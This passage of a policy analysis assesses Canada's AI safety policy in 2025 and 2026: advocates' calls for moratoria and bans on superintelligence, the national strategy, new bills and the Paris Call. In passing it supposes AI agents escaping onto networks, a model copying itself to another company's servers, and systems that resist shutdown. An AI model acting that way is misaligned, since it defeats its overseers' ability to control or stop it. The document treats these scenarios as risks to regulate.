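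In June, BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) reported that others had since taken up the idea of a coalition. In November, Canada signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security alongside other countries and developers including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026). The Next Web reported that neither the United States nor China signed, and that the declaration set no common limits on risk.

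### A Canadian moratorium after all

On 9 March 2026 Tessari L'Allié opened the industry committee's new study of AI with a more urgent message. He had cut the four actions to three, leaving out the national conversation (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 027*, 2026). "We had AI that could talk," he told MPs. "We now have AI that can act." He said a jump in capabilities since December had produced AI agents, which work on a goal by themselves for hours and can send emails, make payments and fix their own mistakes.

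He said these agents had the capabilities AIGS had wanted AIDA to ban, so Canada should place "an immediate moratorium" on the latest generation of them. He also wanted Ottawa to work with AI companies, data centres and internet providers to find out which agents were running on Canadian networks, and he wanted security agencies to develop ways to shut them down.

Six weeks after playing down new regulation, he called for a drastic measure, a moratorium on AI agents. This is hard to reconcile with his warning about countries that pause alone. His opening statement did not specify whether the moratorium would cover using agents or developing them. A ban on use would deprive Canadian businesses of a valuable tool without stopping foreign agents from attacking Canadian networks, while a ban on development would affect few of the leading companies. The monitoring proposal is easier to defend,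 because the government needs to know about an escaped agent wherever it came from.

Later in the hearing, the Liberal Michael Ma asked whether Canada needed legislation to protect people's data when AI agents share it by accident. After saying that his knowledge of data sovereignty was limited, Tessari L'Allié replied that "we broadly support what was in the previous bill, Bill C-27", and went on to call European standards a baseline. He was most likely endorsing the bill's privacy protections rather than calling for AIDA's return.

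Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc asked how to broaden the national conversation. Tessari L'Allié still wanted wide consultation on jobs, where he thought Canada had a few more years. He thought safety was too complex and fast-moving for that, so the government would have to "act first to protect the public and explain later, unfortunately". In the white paper, by contrast, he had called for extensive public consultation on whether to pursue AGI at all, and for consultations to inform the global talks.

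Acting before consulting the public makes sense in an emergency, such as an AI agent spreading through hospital networks. It makes much less sense for a treaty or a lasting ban, because officials would need months to prepare one and could consult the public during that time. AIDA's drafters also put off consultation, and critics were still attacking them for it when the bill died.

### ControlAI's case for moving first

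Andrea Miotti, founder of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, gave the ethics committee a different order of priorities in the second hour of its January meeting. Miotti also wanted an international prohibition and a coalition of middle powers to prepare for it, but asked Canada to immediately ban developing superintelligence on its own soil, as an example to others. The ban would not cover specialised AI, such as systems that detect cancer in medical images.

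Miotti's main precedent was human cloning. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, Japan and the United Kingdom banned human reproductive cloning, and scores of countries followed. But cloning promised little money or military power, so countries gave up little by banning it. Miotti also cited the conferences on nuclear disarmament that began in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, with funding from a Canadian industrialist. That example fits Tessari L'Allié's approach better, because Canada contributed by bringing people together, which did not depend on a domestic ban.

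Miotti was more concrete than Tessari L'Allié about enforcement. Satellites can detect the data centres used for training, and very few manufacturers make their chips. Governments could require data-centre owners to disclose banned projects, and shut down centres that did not comply. This would make a treaty easier to verify, at least while training needs so much hardware.

The companies racing to build superintelligence are outside Canada, so a domestic ban would require Canada to give up little and would do little directly for Canadians' safety. Its value would be as a signal. Miotti acknowledged that the bill ControlAI had presented to the British prime minister's office had not passed. Tessari L'Allié's moratorium on agents, which ranked lower on his list, would disrupt far more of what Canadians do with AI.

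ControlAI has since found support in Parliament for the international half of its proposal. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* reports that more than 30 MPs and senators backed its Canadian campaign days before the government released its AI strategy in June 2026. They include Senator Colin Deacon, who had criticised both the government and the committee over Bill C-27. The *Campaign Statement* they endorsed calls for Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. It mentions protecting Canadians "at home and abroad" but does not call for a Canadian statute, so politicians can support a treaty without voting for anything that binds a Canadian company.

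Putting a treaty first is politically risky because it gives MPs who hear that domestic action cannot protect Canadians a good excuse to leave domestic law alone, and ministers can point to international meetings as progress. Yet a treaty would still require a domestic law. The federal government can ratify an agreement by itself, but Parliament has to legislate before new prohibitions bind Canadian companies. Canada would also find it awkward to ask China to open its data centres to inspectors if it had no legal power to inspect its own.

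Putting a treaty first strengthens the case for a short statute over another broad law like AIDA, whose rules on hiring tools and content moderation would do nothing to help negotiate a treaty. The statute would ban the most dangerous capabilities, make data centres report large training runs and give inspectors access. AIGS proposed most of these powers in 2023. A bill limited to them would be quicker to pass than AIDA, and Canada could offer it as a model in treaty talks.

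## What the Carney government has done, measured against his requests

In February 2025 Tessari L'Allié asked for a Ministry of AI with a seat at Cabinet. Later that year Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence. *Canada's AI task force is split* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Ottawa's central AI secretariat moved into the industry department to support him. Solomon therefore has a seat at Cabinet but no ministry of his own. AIGS can fairly say it had asked for the appointment, but that does not show that its advice caused Carney to make it.

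### From a new minister to a national strategy

Solomon took office promising that Canada would not "over-index" on AI regulation. paNOW's *Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy* (2025) reports him saying that Canada would not act alone if the United States and China were not interested in governing AI. In December 2025 he said he would bring back the privacy part of Bill C-27 but not its "all-encompassing attempt to regulate AI".

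He also appointed a 28-member task force to advise on a new national strategy. Its members disagreed on whether Canada needed new rules. Benjamin Bergen, then president of a lobby group for growing technology firms, argued that Ottawa was too late to shape the most advanced models and too early to regulate uses that might emerge later. Daniel Debow, chair of the advocacy group Build Canada, warned that new regulations could stifle adoption. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, preferred a coordinating unit to help each department apply existing laws to AI.

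Other members wanted binding duties. Shelly Bruce, a former head of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic spy agency, proposed minimum security terms for large or widely used models and mandatory reports of critical incidents and near misses. Doyin Adeyemi, a law and management student, wanted to prohibit uses such as real-time biometric surveillance. Taylor Owen of McGill University suggested a digital safety commission that could audit algorithms and penalise companies. None of the proposals Hemmadi describes would have banned a capability such as self-replication. Bruce's proposal came closest to AIGS's approach, because her security terms would apply to a large model whatever its use.

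The strategy Carney launched on 4 June 2026, AI for All, is mainly an economic plan. He announced targets of $200 billion in additional growth and 250,000 AI-related jobs over five years, and wants to raise AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034. Global News reported that the safety measures include $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), the federal body that studies AI risks, as well as a certification programme to identify trustworthy products. Olivier Blais, a task force member, had proposed a similar trust label.

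The strategy contains no plan for a general AI law. Lawyers interviewed in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* (Mach, 2026) expected Ottawa to spread safeguards across several other laws instead. One, Max Jarvie, noted that the plan had much less on how companies should develop AI. He thought the government had left this gap deliberately, to keep Canada at the forefront of development, and would deal with harms after they occurred. Tessari L'Allié's case rests on the claim that some of those harms would be irreparable.

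The spending follows a pattern he had already complained about. A BetaKit headline accompanying *Canada's AI strategy promises to protect citizens* (McLauchlan, 2026) put the strategy's total at $2.3 billion. CAISI's $50 million is about 2% of that, though the total for safety is higher because the government also promised money for AI standards and work on cyber defence.

### Two bills and a consultation

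The government introduced its main privacy and online safety bills after Carney launched the strategy. *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a consultation paper from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, explains what the bills would do.

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would set online safety rules for social media services and chatbots. Its chatbot rules target systems that deceptively pose as humans or licensed professionals, encourage emotional dependency, or promote self-harm, violence or suicide. Social media companies would also have to label synthetic images, video and audio that people are likely to mistake for real.

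Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, would give Canadians stronger protection for their personal information. Organisations would have to be more open about how automated systems use that information to make significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend to them.

Both bills were still proposals when the department wrote its paper in the summer of 2026. On 23 September, The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026) described the chatbot rules as proposed, and no report of either bill becoming law by early December has turned up.

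Parliament has passed narrower measures on non-consensual sexual deepfakes (Bill C-16) and AI-enabled misinformation in elections (Bill C-25). Tessari L'Allié had supported changing the Criminal Code to address deepfakes, so Bill C-16 gives him at least part of what he wanted. Bill C-34 would act against chatbots that pretend to be human, which goes some way towards the GUARD Act, the US bill he broadly endorsed. The department's description of Bill C-34 does not mention a ban on AI companions for minors, which the GUARD Act includes.

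The department's paper goes beyond the two bills. It seeks views on five areas:

- identifying AI-generated content;
- telling people when they are dealing with an AI system;
- giving users and businesses better information about how systems work and where they fail;
- tracking serious incidents;
- tracking what AI agents do.

The department made no commitment to act on any of these.

Its discussion of incidents is the most useful part for the risks AIGS worries about. Companies may stay silent about incidents because reporting them can invite lawsuits or regulatory action. The department points to aviation, where people can report problems confidentially, with protection from most liability, and the whole industry learns from the data. AIGS's briefs did not include this kind of protection.

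For now, no Canadian AI law would require a laboratory to report that an unreleased model had copied itself to another company's servers. A voluntary federal code recommends that developers keep a database of incidents, but only after deployment. Bill C-8, a cybersecurity law, covers designated operators in sectors such as banking, energy and telecommunications. If the model copied itself onto a bank's critical systems, the bank might have to report the intrusion, but the laboratory would not.

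The section on agents overlaps with Tessari L'Allié's March 2026 request that Ottawa find out which agents are running on Canadian networks. But the department's main example is a shopping agent that orders twelve packages instead of one package of twelve. The section also acknowledges that people can use agents for cyberattacks, and that it is hard to tell which agent did what when they interact. It does not propose the emergency shutdown methods he wanted security agencies to develop.

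### The September debate and the Paris Call

In September 2026 the risk of human extinction from AI became a mainstream political subject. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI development should slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed.

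Solomon called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing". Asked at a Montreal conference whether AI posed an existential risk, he did not answer directly, according to Karadeglija. "We take all the risks seriously," he said, and pointed to the funding for CAISI. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, was more openly sceptical on the same panel. He said that people who put the chance of extinction at 10% were presenting a gut feeling as a measurement, and that a few Silicon Valley companies should not set the rules for everyone else.

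Gomez is right about the percentages, but a risk nobody can measure may still be large. Tessari L'Allié's argument relies on forecasts of when AGI will arrive, not on such percentages.

That day Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, a non-profit founded by the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to build AI that is safe by design. Canada's share is $150 million, three times what the strategy gave CAISI. Investment in safety research was one of Tessari L'Allié's five requests from February 2025, and this is the government's most substantial response to any of them.

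Carney proposed a global "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. In The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), Solomon says he discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts and that the board would evaluate models before their release. This went clearly beyond his position in 2025. Canada was now discussing oversight of frontier models with its allies, even though Washington was no more interested in regulation than before and Trump was calling the warnings a hoax.

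When asked the next day whether Canada was leading these efforts, Solomon cited domestic legislation, including the chatbot rules, and the LawZero investment. Neither would give Canada the power to test a model before release. The Financial Stability Board relies on national authorities to implement its recommendations, and Canada has no AI regulator that could implement those of a technology board.

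In October Solomon travelled to London, where Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their AI security partnership (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). On 9 November Canada joined France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands in backing the Paris Call. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which is close to what Tessari L'Allié has told MPs.

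Nichols reports that the ten companies that signed agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The promise to shut systems down addresses one of AIGS's main fears, but it assumes the company will still be able to do so. AIGS wanted to ban systems that resist shutdown. It is also unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

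### How his main requests have fared

Neither Tessari L'Allié nor AIGS is known to have reacted publicly to the strategy, the two bills or the Paris Call, so the ratings in this table are an outside comparison, not his own. A bill that has not become law counts, at most, as partly meeting a request.

| Request | Rating, December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ban unacceptable capabilities | Unmet | Bill C-34 targets harmful chatbot behaviour towards users, not self-replication or resistance to shutdown |
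| Cover research as well as release | Unmet | The strategy has no binding safety duties for models in development |
| Create an independent AI regulator | Unmet | CAISI researches and evaluates AI but is not a regulator |
| Make a named person or the developer liable | Unmet | The industry department is still asking who should be responsible even for disclosure |
| Require AI labelling | Partly met | Bill C-34 would bind social media companies, but not the developers of AI systems |
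| Set up an AGI task force chaired by the prime minister | Unmet | Solomon's task force was an expert panel on the national strategy |
| Host a global summit on AGI by early 2026 | Unmet | Canada hosted G7 technology ministers in December 2025 and later signed the Paris Call, but neither was a Canadian summit on AGI |

The "unmet" label is harshest for the summit request. Tessari L'Allié wanted a summit to start negotiations, and Canada has since helped start some, though later than he asked and with no sign yet of a treaty.

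Labelling is the only legal request in the table for which there is a bill. The EU, California, South Korea and China already require AI companies to help people identify AI-generated content. The department shares his doubt that labels will stop people who want to deceive, and also worries that once labels are common, people may assume anything without one is authentic.

The government did better on some requests not listed in the table. It appointed a minister, funded LawZero and held a national consultation in October 2025 that drew more than 11,300 responses. The consultation partly met his request for a national conversation, but the government asked mainly how to speed up safe adoption, support Canadian companies and build trust. He had wanted to ask Canadians whether anyone should pursue AGI at all. Civil liberties groups and dozens of academics objected that industry dominated the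 process, and some of them started their own "people's consultation".

Overall, the Carney government has been willing to spend money on AI safety and discuss it with allies, but not to restrict what a Canadian laboratory may build.

### Is Ottawa right to avoid a general AI law?

The best argument for the government's course is competitiveness. Ariel Laver, a technology lawyer at Fasken, told Mach that people in the industry feared AIDA might be even more restrictive than the EU AI Act. A country with a smaller economy than the United States or the EU would struggle to keep AI companies if it had the strictest rules, because they could move to a bigger market with lighter ones. When Solomon ruled out bringing back the AI law in October 2025, he too said businesses had to stay competitive.

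This is a good reason not to revive AIDA as it was, because its duties covered ordinary business tools such as hiring software. It is a weaker reason to reject a short law on the most dangerous capabilities, which would affect very few Canadian companies. Cohere, the company most likely to face such a law, has already accepted some independent testing by signing the Paris Call. A similar duty in Canadian law would burden it less now than in 2024, when it was asking MPs to limit outside assessments.

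Ottawa may also find it hard to judge Cohere's interests impartially. It plans to invest up to $1.6 billion in the company, according to BetaKit coverage that Nichols links to. An investment that large would worsen the conflict of interest that AIGS had seen in letting the industry department police AI companies.

The government also deserves credit for speed. It introduced Bill C-16 in December 2025, and Parliament had passed it by the following summer, whereas Bill C-27 spent two and a half years in Parliament and never left committee. Narrow bills on deepfakes are easier to agree on than a law for a whole technology. The same reasoning favours a short, separate bill on frontier AI, which would fit Tessari L'Allié's plans, but the government has so far used its targeted AI laws for other issues.

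Some people who share Tessari L'Allié's concerns support acting with allies. "Canada is too small by itself to have an influence," Bengio said in *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone* (Hemmadi, 2025). Paul Samson, president of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, said officials from other countries had privately told him they wanted Canada to do more. Few countries are well placed to start international talks, but Samson thought Canada was "a little bit shy" because of Trump and the American technology companies.

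Neither man's argument justifies delaying domestic rules. Bengio also wanted developers to be required to disclose their systems' capabilities and risks, and independent auditors or insurers to check their work. Canada could adopt such rules while it negotiates, and would then have an example to show the countries it hopes to persuade.

Critics of AI for All have focused on its lack of binding rules. Experts and industry leaders told McLauchlan that the document proposed no new measures to regulate how companies and individuals use AI, and that it repeated earlier promises of privacy and online safety laws. Melissa Lantsman, the Conservative deputy leader, said the promised safety and security were "nowhere to be found". Avi Lewis, the NDP leader, wanted a robust regulatory framework before the country rushed ahead, noting that Canada regulates every other industry "from forestry to banking".

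Bills C-34 and C-36 have since addressed part of this criticism, because they would impose legal duties on chatbots, social media companies and organisations that handle personal data. The criticism still applies to frontier AI, where Canada relies on a voluntary code, a research institute and an international declaration with no clear means of enforcement. The certification programme is unlikely to fill this gap. The government does not describe it as compulsory, so a company with a dangerous model could choose not to apply.
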